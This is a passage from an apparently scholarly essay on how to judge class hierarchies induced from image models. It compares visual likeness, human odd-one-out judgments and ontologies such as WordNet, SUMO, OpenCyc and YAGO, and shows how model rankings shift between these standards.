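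*Not just a matter of semantics* (Brust and Denzler, 2018) found a much weaker link on CIFAR-100. It combined five measures of visual likeness, including differences between raw pixels and the rate at which trained classifiers confuse two classes, and correlated the result with five WordNet measures over all pairs of classes. The correlation was 0.23, against 0.17 for a baseline that records only whether two classes are the same, so WordNet added little. For the classifiers' confusions alone, the correlation was 0.39 against a baseline of 0.21. The mistakes of trained networks follow WordNet more closely than general visual likeness does, which Brust and Denzler attribute to the networks' capacity for abstraction. This also helps to explain why GoogLeNet's features gave higher values, although the two studies differ too much for a direct comparison.

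The five visual measures hardly agreed with one another, with an average correlation of 0.17, which is the study's most awkward finding for the visual view. The five WordNet measures averaged 0.89, although they all draw on the same database. Anyone scoring a tree against visual likeness therefore has to decide first which kind of likeness counts. Using the model's own weights as the definition does not help, because every induced hierarchy would then be correct by construction.

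The disagreements are easy to understand. *Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs* (2015) compared the nearest neighbours of several ImageNet classes by visual likeness and in WordNet. *Egyptian cat* had much the same neighbours in both, but *football helmet* was close to *soccer ball* visually and far from it in WordNet. In Brust and Denzler's results, the three strongest disagreements all paired *forest* with an animal that people usually photograph in front of trees.

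### Where WordNet suits pictures badly

Some complaints about WordNet concern its shape. Kim, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Coarse-to-Fine*, wanted a compressed image format that sends enough information to recognise a broad class first and the details later. When they cut WordNet at a depth that gives ten groups, most of ImageNet's 1,000 classes fell under *animal*, so the first stage would have told the receiver almost nothing. They clustered CLIP embeddings instead and got groups of more even size. They then checked the groups with Wu-Palmer similarity,

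2 · depth(LCA(a, b)) / (depth(a) + depth(b)),

with WordNet as the taxonomy. For *vulture*, this gives 0.88 with *kite* (the bird) and 0.32 with *airliner*. The average was 0.583 within the CLIP groups and 0.426 between them, a gap of 0.157, while the groups cut from WordNet had a gap of 0.202. The learned groups thus retain much of WordNet's order. However, Kim and colleagues embedded the class names as text, so their result supports learned hierarchies in general more than visual ones.

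One can also repair the taxonomy. *Free-Grained Hierarchical Visual Recognition* (2025) calls WordNet's hierarchy noisy and inconsistent, and replaces it with three levels of 20, 127 and 505 classes. The new hierarchy drops abstract nodes such as *entity* and *whole* and starts from classes such as *dog* and *vehicle*, on the principle that this level is the most visually distinctive. Every link is still an is-a relation, but the levels were chosen on visual grounds.

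Visible features can distinguish closely related classes that a taxonomy does not separate. In *Evaluation of Output Embeddings for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, Akata, Reed and colleagues (2014) tested a system on classes it had no training pictures of, giving it only a description of each class. Descriptions based on WordNet similarities gave 51.2% accuracy on animals and 20.6% on bird species. Lists of attributes such as colour and texture, rated by people, gave 66.7% and 50.1%. WordNet lacks many of the species, so the researchers had to place all the albatrosses, for example, at the same distance from their parent. An ontology with that gap cannot be used to judge which albatrosses a model should group together.

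*Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (2025) notes that members of *equine* look more alike than members of the broader class *animal*. A hierarchy based on visual likeness should therefore reproduce *equine* more easily than *animal*.

Training a model to follow a taxonomy can also make it worse at finding pictures of exactly the right class. *What Drives Hierarchy-Aware Image Retrieval?* (2026) reports that a search system trained on the full taxonomy had a precision of 0.55 on this task, instead of 0.67. The system was better at finding pictures from the right broader group than one trained on a shuffled taxonomy with the same group sizes, but that gain is less surprising because the test used the same taxonomy as the training.

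Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the use. In *Hierarchy-based Image Embeddings for Semantic Image Retrieval*, Barz and Denzler (2018) argue that someone who searches with a picture of an orange would rather see apples than orange tulips. They cite an earlier network that learned to treat pears as similar to bottles because of their shape and colour, and conclude that pictures alone do not teach a model the difference between fruit and containers.

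### When the background holds a group together

The shared sky makes the bird and plane example persuasive, but it also weakens it, because the sky is background and not part of either object. A model that relies on backgrounds can still score well on ordinary test pictures, so an induced hierarchy's higher accuracy does not show that its groups are based on the right features.

Wan and colleagues took a network trained on CIFAR-10 and showed it pictures of seashores, a class it had never seen. The network sent 88% of them to a node that the researchers describe as "vehicle with blue context", and most of those ended at *ship*, although many of the pictures contained no object at all. It had evidently learned to associate water with ships, which would matter a great deal in a system that watches for ships. The visual tree helped by exposing this problem, but a standard that accepts any grouping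 by appearance would not have counted it as an error.

*LCA-on-the-Line* (Shi, Gare and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point with ostriches. A model that recognises ostriches by the grass around them will tend to confuse them with lions, while one that has learned their long legs and necks will confuse them with flamingos or cranes. Both models use visual likeness, but only the second uses the likeness of the animals themselves, and its mistakes stay close to the ostrich in WordNet. In a simulation, Shi and colleagues trained one small model on features that followed the hierarchy and another on features that did not. The first was less accurate on the original data but more accurate once the data changed.

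They then tested 75 real models, measuring the distance in WordNet between each model's wrong answers on ImageNet and the right ones. This distance predicted accuracy on four collections of unusual pictures, such as sketches, with absolute correlations between 0.84 and 0.96. The correlations for ImageNet accuracy were only 0.09 to 0.52, partly because models trained with language follow a different trend from those trained without it. On a fifth collection, which closely resembles ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet was the better predictor, at 0.98 against 0.58.

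The study also gives the visual view some support. When Shi and colleagues replaced WordNet with hierarchies clustered from the models' own image features, the average correlations on the four unusual collections were still between 0.66 and 0.93. A learned hierarchy can therefore serve much of the same purpose as WordNet, perhaps because most of its groups are based on the objects themselves. However, the finding concerns a model's mistakes, which could be sensible even if a few of its classes are oddly placed.

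The pictures used for the check may also produce a suspicious group. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) tested methods that use example pictures to locate a concept inside a network, covering more than 50 concepts and seven kinds of network. The methods often captured the background along with the concept and did worse on road scenes, so a check based on them could miss a network's failure to recognise animals on a road. Class averages over photographs can have the same problem, and Schwalbe and colleagues leave removing it to future work. The edited pictures that Keser and colleagues suggest would help here too. If changing the backgrounds moved *bird* away from *plane*, the sky had caused the grouping. Otherwise, the likeness would have to lie in the objects, perhaps in their wings.

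## The case for human judgments as the standard

If "human concepts" means the way people sort things, the direct test of a model is to ask people. An ontology is a less direct source, because a small number of lexicographers or logicians wrote it, and it holds only the distinctions that fit their format. Photographs aren't enough to determine how people sort things either, as the case of the fox, the starfish and the cat showed. Muttenthaler and colleagues use people's choices in such cases as their standard, and large collections of these choices now exist.

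### From odd-one-out choices to a similarity matrix

A person who picks the odd one out of three pictures also identifies the most similar pair. The task requires no category names, so it doesn't push people towards a particular taxonomy. The largest collection uses THINGS, a database of pictures of 1,854 kinds of object, and contains 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people. People have judged less than half a percent of the more than one billion possible triplets.

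Researchers fill the gaps by fitting a vector to each object. In the form that Muttenthaler and colleagues use, the similarity s of two objects is the product of their vectors, and the probability that people pick a and b as the closest pair among a, b and c is

P(a, b) = e^s(a,b) / (e^s(a,b) + e^s(a,c) + e^s(b,c)).

Fitting adjusts the vectors until people's choices become probable. Suppose fox and cat have a similarity of 2, and starfish has a similarity of 0.5 with each of them. The exponentials of these three similarities are about 7.39, 1.65 and 1.65, so P(fox, cat) is 7.39/10.69, or 0.69, and the model predicts that about seven in ten people would leave out the starfish.

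The fitted vectors give a similarity for every pair of objects, including pairs that no one has judged together. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) use published vectors with 66 numbers per object and define the dissimilarity of two objects as 1 minus the correlation between their vectors. This gives a matrix with 1.7 million different pairs. They compute the same kind of matrix for a model and compare the two by Spearman's rank correlation. One can also score a model without a matrix by counting how often it picks the same odd one out of a triplet as people do, which guessing would achieve a third of the time.

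Mehta and Bonner cluster the human matrix with average linkage, the rule Schwalbe and colleagues use for their models, but only to order the objects in a chart. A complete human tree built this way would be binary, like the models' trees, so comparing them would avoid one source of mismatch that arises when the models' trees are compared with hand-written hierarchies.

### How closely models match people

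People often disagree about the odd one out, which limits how accurate any model can be. For THINGS, Muttenthaler and colleagues put this limit at 66.67%. The seven ordinary vision models they tested scored between 34.84% and 51.24%. The smaller version of SigLIP, a relative of CLIP and one of the model families in the 2026 ontology study, reached 43.20%.

To find out where in the hierarchy models and people disagree, the researchers collected a second set of choices, called Levels, from 473 people. Its triplets are of three kinds: "broad" triplets have pictures from three different categories, "fine" ones have all three from the same category, and "boundary" ones have two from one category and the third from another. Five people judged each triplet. The table shows how often three of the models agreed with the majority, before and after the researchers retrained them on human-like choices.

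| | Broad | Fine | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L, trained on ImageNet labels | 35.45% → 68.60% | 40.75% → 59.51% | 93.67% → 94.24% |
| SigLIP, smaller version | 46.88% → 68.47% | 53.44% → 60.94% | 81.96% → 93.75% |
| DINOv2, trained without labels | 57.38% → 68.56% | 57.72% → 62.24% | 89.74% → 93.45% |
| One person against the others | 61.92% | 65.92% | 89.21% |

Before retraining, ViT-L was the best model at spotting the picture from a different category but the worst on broad triplets, where it did little better than guessing. Its training had separated the classes without arranging them as people would. The retrained models can exceed the human figure because they have learned the typical answer and give it more consistently than a single person does.

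THINGS has too few pictures to retrain a large model directly. Lampinen and Greff explain that large models retrained this way soon overfit and lose other skills. The team instead trained a small adapter on top of a larger SigLIP model, which raised its THINGS accuracy from 44.24% to 61.70%. This "teacher" then picked the odd one out in ten million triplets of ImageNet pictures, and the other models learned to reproduce its answers.

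Some of the improvement came from the teacher itself, not from people. In a control without the human-trained adapter, ViT-L still rose from 35.45% to 57.75% on broad triplets. DINOv2 fell from 57.38% to 49.37%, so the human choices account for its entire gain.

After retraining, pictures from the same everyday category were closer together, and pictures from different broad categories were further apart. Muttenthaler and colleagues took those categories from WordNet, so learning from people also brought the models closer to WordNet's hierarchy. The procedure contributed to this by drawing two pictures of each triplet from one cluster and the third from another. The retrained models were also better at learning a class from a single example in 32 of 40 tests. By contrast, accuracy fell when Schwalbe and colleagues moved embeddings towards a SUMO tree, although the two teams changed their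 models in very different ways.

Mehta and Bonner improved neural networks' agreement with people without training them on human judgments. They ordered ImageNet's pictures along the main directions in which CLIP's embeddings vary. Splitting the pictures at the median of the first direction gives two classes, splitting them again along the second gives four, and a third split gives eight. They trained small networks from scratch to predict only these classes, and compared them with a network trained on the same pictures to predict ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes.

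The network with eight classes matched the human matrix better than the one with 1,000, both overall and for 82% of the individual objects. It also scored higher than every ready-made model in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3, though Mehta and Bonner did not test those differences for statistical significance. Its labels came from CLIP, so it depended indirectly on CLIP's training on millions of captions. But eight classes defined by hand, from the distinctions natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor, also produced a better match than the 1,000 classes.

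A network trained on only eight classes has little reason to tell a cat from a dog, yet it can score well on THINGS because most of the 1.7 million pairs combine objects from different broad groups, such as a gorilla and an engine. A model can get a high correlation by keeping animals, food and vehicles apart, even if it arranges the animals badly. The THINGS score is therefore good evidence about the top of a hierarchy but weak evidence about the lower levels, which is why the fine triplets in Levels are useful.

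### Everyday categories are not a strict tree

Psychologists found well before these models existed that people do not treat all levels of a hierarchy alike. Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976), in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*, asked 200 students to list the attributes of things named at three levels, such as furniture, chair and kitchen chair. After judges corrected the lists, *furniture* had no shared attributes. Classes one level down, such as *chair*, had 7.0 on average, and those below them, such as *kitchen chair*, had 7.8. The researchers call the middle level basic. It is the most general level at which the members of a class share many attributes, have similar shapes, and people handle them with similar movements.

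The depth of the basic level varies. Rosch and colleagues had expected the basic level for living things to be *maple* and *eagle*, but found it was *tree* and *bird*. Students named 14 shared attributes for birds in general and only two more for particular birds such as eagles.

Hollink, Bilgin and van Ossenbruggen (2020) point out in *Is it a Fruit, an Apple or a Granny Smith?* that ontologies usually do not mark this level. The hierarchical consistency score doesn't account for it either, because every edge has equal weight. Misplacing a dog breed, about which most people have few expectations, can lower a model's score as much as misplacing a chair. Hollink and colleagues labelled 518 WordNet concepts as basic or not and trained a classifier to predict the label. The score could use labels like these to give more weight to the links that matter most to people.

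Membership in a category also comes in degrees. In *Natural categories* (McCloskey and Glucksberg, 1978), 30 students decided in two sessions whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, but disagreed about bookends, and many changed their answers about such borderline items between sessions. An is-a link is either present or absent, so an ontology has to either classify bookends as furniture or leave them out.

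*A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories* (Hampton, 1982) presents the most direct challenge to a strict hierarchy. Hampton asked 20 students whether various objects were chairs, whether chairs were furniture, and whether the same objects were furniture. Ten said that a car seat is a chair and that chairs are furniture, but denied that a car seat is furniture. Eight said a car seat is both a chair and furniture. In a second experiment, 14 of the 15 students who counted clocks as furniture said that Big Ben was a clock but not furniture. Transitivity failed in 22% of the relevant answers in the first experiment and 21% in the second. These percentages don't show how common the pattern is in everyday life, because Hampton chose the objects to produce it.

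One explanation for the intransitive answers is that "chair" has two senses, one for car seats and another for furniture. Hampton tested this on the 44 objects for which between a quarter and three quarters of the answers were intransitive. If ambiguity were the cause, the people who didn't answer intransitively should have kept to one sense and put the object outside both classes. They did so in 230 cases but put the object inside both classes in 232, so ambiguity can explain at most about half of the objects.

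Hampton concludes that people take "chairs are furniture" to mean that chairs are typically furniture. A car seat resembles a chair because it has a back and someone sits on it, while a chair resembles other furniture because it has legs and stands in a home. These similarities depend on different features, so a car seat may not resemble furniture much.

Embeddings can hold the same pattern, with *car seat* near *chair*, *chair* near *table*, and *car seat* far from *table*. Clustering cannot preserve all of it, because each class gets a single place in the tree. If *car seat* is merged with *chair* first, any later merge that includes *chair* also includes *car seat*. This is a reason to compare a model's similarities with people's similarity judgments before turning either into a tree.

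### What defenders of ontologies can reply

One reply comes from Hampton himself, who expects that most people would say no if asked whether *all* chairs are furniture and then shown the counterexamples. In an ontology, "chair is-a furniture" means that all chairs are furniture, so his participants may have answered a different question. A developer who wants a system to draw valid inferences needs the strict sense, even if few people use it in conversation.

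A more practical problem is that human judgments cover too few concepts. THINGS has 1,854 objects, while WordNet has about 117,000 entries. Most people could not sort the 200 kinds of bird in the CUB dataset by anything except appearance, and collecting judgments from ornithologists would be slow. Muttenthaler and colleagues use their teacher model's predictions in place of missing human judgments. That works for training, but using those predictions as a standard would mean grading one model against another, and the teacher matches people on only 61.70% of the THINGS triplets.

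Judgments may also depend on what the researchers tell participants. The instructions for Levels let participants decide by meaning or by appearance, so two people who choose different pictures may both be following the instructions, and the majority answer mixes the two criteria. However, Hampton, Dubois and Yeh found that context changed categorisation only under certain conditions, and that a technical setting did not make people's answers any more all-or-none. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge other limits, including differences between cultures and individuals, and add that a technical system should perhaps not copy every human inconsistency.

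The most important reply is that similarity is not an is-a relation. Someone who picks the starfish as the odd one out from a fox, a cat and a starfish groups the fox with the cat, but this doesn't show whether the reason is that both are carnivores, mammals or furry animals. If a model puts *cat* under the wrong parent, evaluators can use odd-one-out choices to detect the bad grouping but not to identify the right parent. Hampton (2000), in *The Role of Similarity in Natural Categorization*, notes that several theorists doubt whether similarity is defined clearly enough to explain categories.

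This objection is weaker for trees made by clustering, which are also built from similarity and have no names on their inner nodes. Each odd-one-out choice specifies which two of three classes should join first, so a tree can be checked against it. Judgments can therefore test the groups, but naming them and deciding which class contains which still requires an ontology. One could ask people about is-a relations directly, as Hampton did in 1982, but their answers would not always form a hierarchy.

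### Scoring the same models by both standards

Scoring the same models against an ontology and against human judgments would show how much the choice of standard matters. Both scores would have to use the same classes, and the study would need enough models to compare the two rankings. If the rankings agreed, a developer choosing between models could use the ontology, which takes seconds to check. If they differed, the study would have to identify which groups of classes caused the difference and test which standard better predicts errors on new pictures, because the difference alone wouldn't show which standard is better.

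It is unclear whether anyone has run such a study. Schwalbe and colleagues scored their 13 models only against ontologies. Muttenthaler and colleagues used WordNet to choose triplets and to describe how the models changed, but based their scores on human judgments. The closest is an additional experiment by Mehta and Bonner, who trained networks on broad WordNet classes and compared them with human judgments. Networks trained on ten or more of these classes matched people better than the network trained on 1,000 classes. WordNet's upper levels therefore capture distinctions that people also make, but the experiment used WordNet for training, not to produce a second score.

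Much of the material for a full comparison is already available. The pictures in Levels come from ImageNet, whose classes are WordNet entries, and Schwalbe and colleagues have extracted ImageNet trees from all 13 models. Researchers could also test WordNet itself, using the distances between its entries to choose the odd one out in each triplet. If those choices matched the majority's less often than one person's choices match those of the others, WordNet would be a poor substitute for asking people, at least for the classes tested.

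## How far WordNet, SUMO, OpenCyc and YAGO agree

A published ontology can stand in for common knowledge only if the choice of ontology makes little difference. Schwalbe and colleagues used SUMO, OpenCyc and YAGO 3 as standards and linked the image classes to each through WordNet. Mammals have much the same ancestor classes in WordNet and SUMO, yet the 13 models rank in a different order on each of the three standards.

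### Who built them, and why

WordNet began at Princeton in the mid-1980s. The psychologist George A. Miller headed the project, according to ACL's *WordNet*. An is-a link joins two word senses and holds when English speakers accept that one thing is a kind of the other. *Tree Methods for Hierarchical Classification in Parallel* (Heinsen, 2022) arranges all 117,659 entries of version 3.0 on 20 levels. The branches differ greatly in depth. *Visual Concept Ontology for Image Annotations* (Botorek, Budikova and Zezula, 2014) reports 15 more general entries above *white rhinoceros* and 7 above *river Thames*.

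Volunteers now maintain Open English Wordnet, a successor to Princeton's WordNet. Its recent editions have added or improved entries such as *tablet* (the computer). The 2024 edition has 120,630 entries, compared with 117,791 in Princeton's version 3.1, according to a size table reproduced by Ecosyste.ms.

Niles and Pease built SUMO, the Suggested Upper Merged Ontology, at Teknowledge Corporation so that different programs could share one set of definitions, and proposed it to a working group of the standards body IEEE. *Towards a Standard Upper Ontology* describes how they merged existing ontologies and dropped concepts that seemed useful only to philosophers, a judgment they call "somewhat subjective". One heated debate was over whether objects and processes are different in kind. SUMO separates them, partly because its editors wanted to include other theories that do. The top of an ontology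 thus depends partly on its editors' preferences. An is-a link in SUMO is a logical statement from which a program can draw conclusions.

SUMO had 654 terms in July 2001. Pease and Benzmueller, in *Ontology Archaeology*, later counted 20,147, most of them in add-on ontologies for fields such as finance and geography. SUMO now has about 25,000, according to its home page. Work on the project continues, with a build of its browser, Sigma, dated July 2026.

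Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to give computers the everyday knowledge that people take for granted. By 2002 the project had taken about 600 person-years. Cyc's classes are collections, such as the collection of all trees, and an is-a link from one collection to another means that every member of the first also belongs to the second. Niles and Pease objected that Lenat's company, Cycorp, had published only a small part of Cyc and that few outsiders had reviewed it. Cycorp released OpenCyc in 2002 with 6,000 concepts. The last version, from 2012, had 239,000 concepts and about two million facts, mostly taxonomic. Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc around March 2017, saying that people mistook the fragment for the whole of Cyc.

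Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken extract YAGO automatically from other sources. Version 3 draws on Wikipedia, WordNet and the place-name database GeoNames, and takes many of its is-a links from WordNet. It has more than 10 million entities and 120 million facts. Version 4, released in 2020, uses Wikidata and the Schema.org vocabulary instead, and version 4.5 followed in 2023. A score against YAGO is therefore hard to interpret without a version number.

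Two of the three standards in the 2026 study, OpenCyc and YAGO 3, will not change again. Scores against them are easy to repeat as long as copies survive, but no editor will correct a wrong link or add new kinds of object.

### Dog and ship from leaf to root

Heinsen quotes both of WordNet's paths for *dog* in full. SUMO's *Mammal comparison table*, from an early version of the ontology, has a path that reaches *Mammal* but not *dog*.

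| Steps from the top | WordNet, through *canine* | WordNet, through *domestic animal* | Early SUMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | entity | entity | Entity |
| 1 | physical entity | physical entity | Physical |
| 2 | object | object | Object |
| 3 | whole | whole | Agent |
| 4 | living thing | living thing | Organism |
| 5 | organism | organism | Animal |
| 6 | animal | animal | Vertebrate |
| 7 | chordate | domestic animal | WarmBloodedVertebrate |
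| 8 | vertebrate | dog | Mammal |
| 9 | mammal | | |
| 10 | placental | | |
| 11 | carnivore | | |
| 12 | canine | | |
| 13 | dog | | |

*Mammal* is nine steps below the top in WordNet and eight in early SUMO. The two paths share seven classes, counting *Physical* and *physical entity* as the same class. Most of the classes they don't share matter little for classifying a photograph of a dog, but SUMO's *WarmBloodedVertebrate*, which contains birds and mammals, matters more. WordNet has nothing between *vertebrate* and *mammal*, so its most specific class containing both birds and cats also contains frogs. All three animals are CIFAR-10 classes. If a model groups *bird* with *cat* and then adds *frog*, early SUMO has a separate class for each of the two groups, but WordNet has only *vertebrate* for both.

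WordNet has a single path for *ship*, which runs ten steps up through *vessel*, *craft*, *vehicle*, *conveyance*, *instrumentality*, *artifact*, *whole*, *object* and *physical entity* to *entity*. It meets the path for *dog* at *whole*. In the SUMO top level that Niles and Pease describe, an object with connected parts is a *SelfConnectedObject*, and one whose parts differ from the whole is a *CorpuscularObject*. A ship is both, since its parts are connected and are not themselves ships. Ships and dogs therefore meet at *Object* if one follows the early path through *Agent*.

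These small differences change the scores even when a model makes no mistake. Suppose the root of a CIFAR-10 tree separates the six animals, all of them vertebrates, from the four vehicles. In WordNet, *vertebrate* is five steps below *whole*, so the edge from the root to the animals gets a hierarchical consistency score of 1/(0.5 × 5) = 0.4. In early SUMO, *vertebrate* is four steps below *Object*, so the same edge gets 0.5.

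YAGO 3 reuses WordNet's links, so *dog* and *ship* should have much the same ancestors in both. Tracing their ancestors in OpenCyc requires an archived copy, because Cycorp no longer distributes the files.

### Shared material

The three standards are not independent of one another or of the classes under test, so good scores on all three would not be three separate confirmations of a model. Barz and Denzler note that the makers of ImageNet derived its classes from WordNet. When Schwalbe and colleagues score an ImageNet tree against YAGO 3, the classes, their descriptions and much of the standard all come from WordNet.

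SUMO's connection with WordNet is looser. Its developers linked every WordNet entry to a SUMO term by hand and found that very many had no equivalent in SUMO. According to Pease and Benzmueller, the team then wrote roughly equivalent concepts for all entries that occurred at least three times in a collection of annotated texts. WordNet thus influenced which mid-level classes SUMO has, but SUMO's editors wrote the is-a links themselves. They have also merged millions of facts from YAGO into SUMO, though Schwalbe and colleagues say they took their graph from SUMO's own source files.

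OpenCyc's origin is more separate from WordNet than SUMO's or YAGO's, since work on Cyc began independently. Scoring against OpenCyc still depends on a mapping from WordNet entries to its concepts, and a wrong match would look like a mistake by the model.

A mapping can also hide differences between classes. SUMO has about 25,000 terms for more than 117,000 WordNet entries, so on average nearly five entries share a term. If several kinds of bird map to the same SUMO term, SUMO provides no information about how a model should arrange them.

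Something like this seems to have happened with the bird dataset CUB. When Schwalbe and colleagues combined text and images, the average score against OpenCyc was exactly 1.0, so all 13 models must have had perfect scores. OpenCyc or the mapping probably has too few distinctions among birds for any arrangement to be wrong, since 13 different models are unlikely to have all arranged 200 kinds of bird flawlessly. Against YAGO 3, the same trees averaged 0.91.

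### From ontologies to comparable graphs

Schwalbe and colleagues kept the SUMO statements that use the predicates *Subclass* and *InstanceOf*. For OpenCyc and YAGO 3, they kept the statements that use the corresponding predicates of the standard web format, *rdfs:subClassOf* and *rdf:type*. They also restricted YAGO to English classes and left out its relations about time, place or the statements themselves.

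Keeping only these links removes much of what distinguishes an ontology from a list of categories. SUMO had more than 4,000 if-then rules when Pease and Benzmueller counted them, and it also records which classes cannot overlap, such as mammals and cold-blooded vertebrates. Such statements could help identify bad groupings, but they do not affect the scores. Cyc divides its knowledge into "microtheories", each of which must be consistent within itself but not with all the others. Combining links from different microtheories into one graph may connect classes through links that hold only in different contexts.

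Treating instance-of links as parent links can also create false ancestors, because instance-of links are not transitive. This can happen only when the instance-of link is above the bottom of a path. If *poodle* is a subclass of *dog* and *dog* is an instance of *species*, the combined graph makes *species* an ancestor of *poodle*, although a poodle is not a species.

Instance links can also create shortcuts. If *dog* and *frog* are both instances of *species*, then *species* is a common ancestor only one step above each, and it may be chosen over *vertebrate* as the class they share. Shorter paths get higher scores, so the shortcut could make a poor grouping look plausible. The image classes are all kinds of things, not individuals, so subclass links should be enough for most of them. Rescoring the same trees without the instance links would show how much those links affect the scores.

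Schwalbe and colleagues remove loops with a depth-first search, which follows links downward as far as possible before turning back. They delete each "back edge", a link to a class that the search has already passed on the way down.

The procedure takes no account of what the classes mean, and its result depends on where the search begins. In an invented loop, *vessel* is above *ship*, *ship* is above *boat*, and *boat* is above *vessel*. Only the last link is clearly wrong. A search that begins at *vessel* goes through *ship* to *boat* and deletes the link from *boat* back to *vessel*. A search that begins at *ship* goes through *boat* to *vessel* and deletes the correct link from *vessel* to *ship*, which leaves *vessel* at the bottom, below *boat*.

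Starting the search at the top of the ontology would avoid many such errors, since the search would then usually enter a loop through its most general class. If a loop has several entrances, the order in which the search tries them still matters. Schwalbe and colleagues specify neither a starting point nor an order. The problem should affect YAGO more than SUMO, which is largely free of loops.

### What a single parent leaves out

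The graphs in the 2026 study allow a class to have several parents, but many other researchers turn WordNet into a tree first. Barz and Denzler explain why with the example of *golf cart*, which WordNet places under both *vehicle* and *golf equipment*. They measure the distance between two classes by the height of their lowest common ancestor above the leaves, divided by the height of the whole hierarchy. By this measure a golf cart is close to both a car and a golf ball, which are far apart from each other.

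Ordinary distances cannot work this way. In a made-up example, if the golf cart is 0.2 from both the car and the golf ball, those two can be at most 0.4 apart, but the hierarchy might put them 0.8 apart. Barz and Denzler wanted to assign each class a point in space so that distances between points matched the hierarchy. Because this is impossible in such a case, they assume the hierarchy is a tree, and for CIFAR-100 they built a simplified tree from WordNet by hand.

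There are several rules for choosing which parent to keep:

- Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, choose the parents that give the greatest depth, so *dog* stays under *canine* and loses *domestic animal*.
- The object detector YOLO-9000 uses a rule that Barz and Denzler describe. It starts from the classes that have only one path to the top, then adds the others by whichever path requires the fewest new nodes. If a wolf has already brought *canine* into the tree, *dog* can join it there at the cost of a single node. With a different set of classes, *domestic animal* might be the cheaper parent.
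- Heinsen keeps one path for each entry and does not say how to choose it.

Each rule discards a true statement. If *domestic animal* is removed, a model gets no credit for grouping dogs with other animals that live with people, even though WordNet contains that class. Removing *canine* instead means the model gets no credit for grouping dogs with wolves. A model could correctly group a golf cart with either cars or golf balls, but a tree allows only one of these groupings, so the other would be scored as an error.

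Keeping both parents can raise the hierarchical consistency score, because the score uses the shortest path between two classes. Suppose a model's tree separates a single class from a mixed group of animals, so that the edge runs from *animal* straight to that class. For *dog*, the path through *domestic animal* has two steps, and the edge gets the full score of 1. For *wolf*, the only path goes through *canine* and has seven steps, so the edge scores 1/(0.5 × 7), or 0.29. The model has placed both animals in the same way and skipped the levels under *canine* for both, but *dog* scores higher because its second parent gives it a shorter path. This applies to YAGO 3 if its graph retains both of WordNet's links for *dog*.

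### Model rankings on the three standards

The models also rank differently depending on the standard, which makes these differences matter more. Schwalbe and colleagues report each model's average score on each standard, taken over four datasets and three ways of computing the class vectors. The averages run from 0.863 to 0.887 on SUMO, from 0.863 to 0.888 on OpenCyc, and from 0.769 to 0.793 on YAGO 3. The table shows six of the 13 models, with their ranks in brackets.

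| Model | SUMO | OpenCyc | YAGO 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 224 | 0.884 (2) | 0.888 (joint 1) | 0.782 (joint 2) |
| SigLIP 384 | 0.887 (1) | 0.879 (9) | 0.793 (1) |
| CLIP RN50x64 | 0.883 (3) | 0.876 (12) | 0.781 (4) |
| CLIP RN50x16 | 0.863 (13) | 0.888 (joint 1) | 0.782 (joint 2) |
| ALIGN | 0.865 (12) | 0.878 (joint 10) | 0.775 (joint 6) |
| FLAVA | 0.874 (joint 10) | 0.863 (13) | 0.769 (joint 12) |

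CLIP RN50x16 ranks last on SUMO but in the top three on OpenCyc. SigLIP 384 ranks first on two ontologies and ninth on the third. Only SigLIP 224 ranks near the top on all three. A developer using this score to pick a model would choose differently depending on the ontology, and someone promoting a particular model could often find an ontology that favored it.

The figures below show how closely the standards agree across the 13 models. Schwalbe and colleagues do not report this, so the figures are Pearson correlations calculated from their published averages, where 1 means the scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 means they have no linear relationship. The last column leaves out the model that most influences each result.

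| Pair of standards | All 13 models | One model left out |
|---|---|---|
| SUMO and OpenCyc | −0.04 | 0.22 (without CLIP RN50x16) |
| SUMO and YAGO 3 | 0.37 | 0.04 (without SigLIP 384) |
| YAGO 3 and OpenCyc | 0.31 | 0.04 (without FLAVA) |

With 13 models, a correlation must reach about 0.55 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of these comes close. The two positive correlations fall nearly to zero when a single model is left out. Even SUMO and YAGO 3, which both draw on WordNet, do not produce reliably similar rankings.

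The models' scores are so close that chance could determine their order, and the different rankings therefore do not show that the ontologies contradict one another. Against each ontology, the best model scores only about 0.025 higher than the worst, while Schwalbe and colleagues report a spread of between 0.056 and 0.085 around each model's average. That spread overstates the uncertainty, because much of it comes from differences between datasets that affect every model. On YAGO 3, for instance, scores average about 0.71 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.82 and 0.91 on CUB. Comparing the models dataset by dataset would remove this part of the variation and show more reliably which differences between models are real.

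The average also gives a few edges a lot of influence. A CIFAR-10 tree has 18 edges and an ImageNet tree has 1,998, but CIFAR-10 and ImageNet count equally, so one CIFAR-10 edge weighs as much as 111 ImageNet edges. If a single edge scores 0.5 instead of 1 in all three of a model's CIFAR-10 trees, the model's overall average falls by about 0.007, which is more than a quarter of the gap between the best and worst models. An extra level in one ontology, like the one between *whole* and *vertebrate*, can have this kind of effect on some models and not on others.

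The ontologies could also be compared without any models. One could extract a tree for the ImageNet classes from SUMO, score it against OpenCyc, and then do the reverse. If SUMO's tree scored only 0.9 against OpenCyc, a model's score of 0.88 would be little reason to fault its hierarchy. The 2026 study does not include this comparison, although the same software could run it in a few minutes. Until someone does, a difference of one or two hundredths between models is too small to show which has the more human-like hierarchy.

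## Ways to compare two trees whose inner nodes differ

The hierarchical consistency score looks up each link of a model's tree in the ontology separately. Other measures compare whole trees. Biologists have developed many of these measures because they often have several family trees for the same species. A model's tree and an ontology share little besides their leaf classes. Clustering produces a binary tree whose inner nodes have guessed names or none. The ontology has its own names for inner nodes, some of which have many children, and its branches vary in depth.

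Three small trees over the same six classes show how the measures behave. Each pair of brackets encloses the classes below one inner node.

- Reference tree: ((cat, dog, horse), frog), (car, truck)
- Mistaken tree: ((cat, dog), (frog, horse)), (car, truck)
- Split tree: (((cat, dog), horse), frog), (car, truck)

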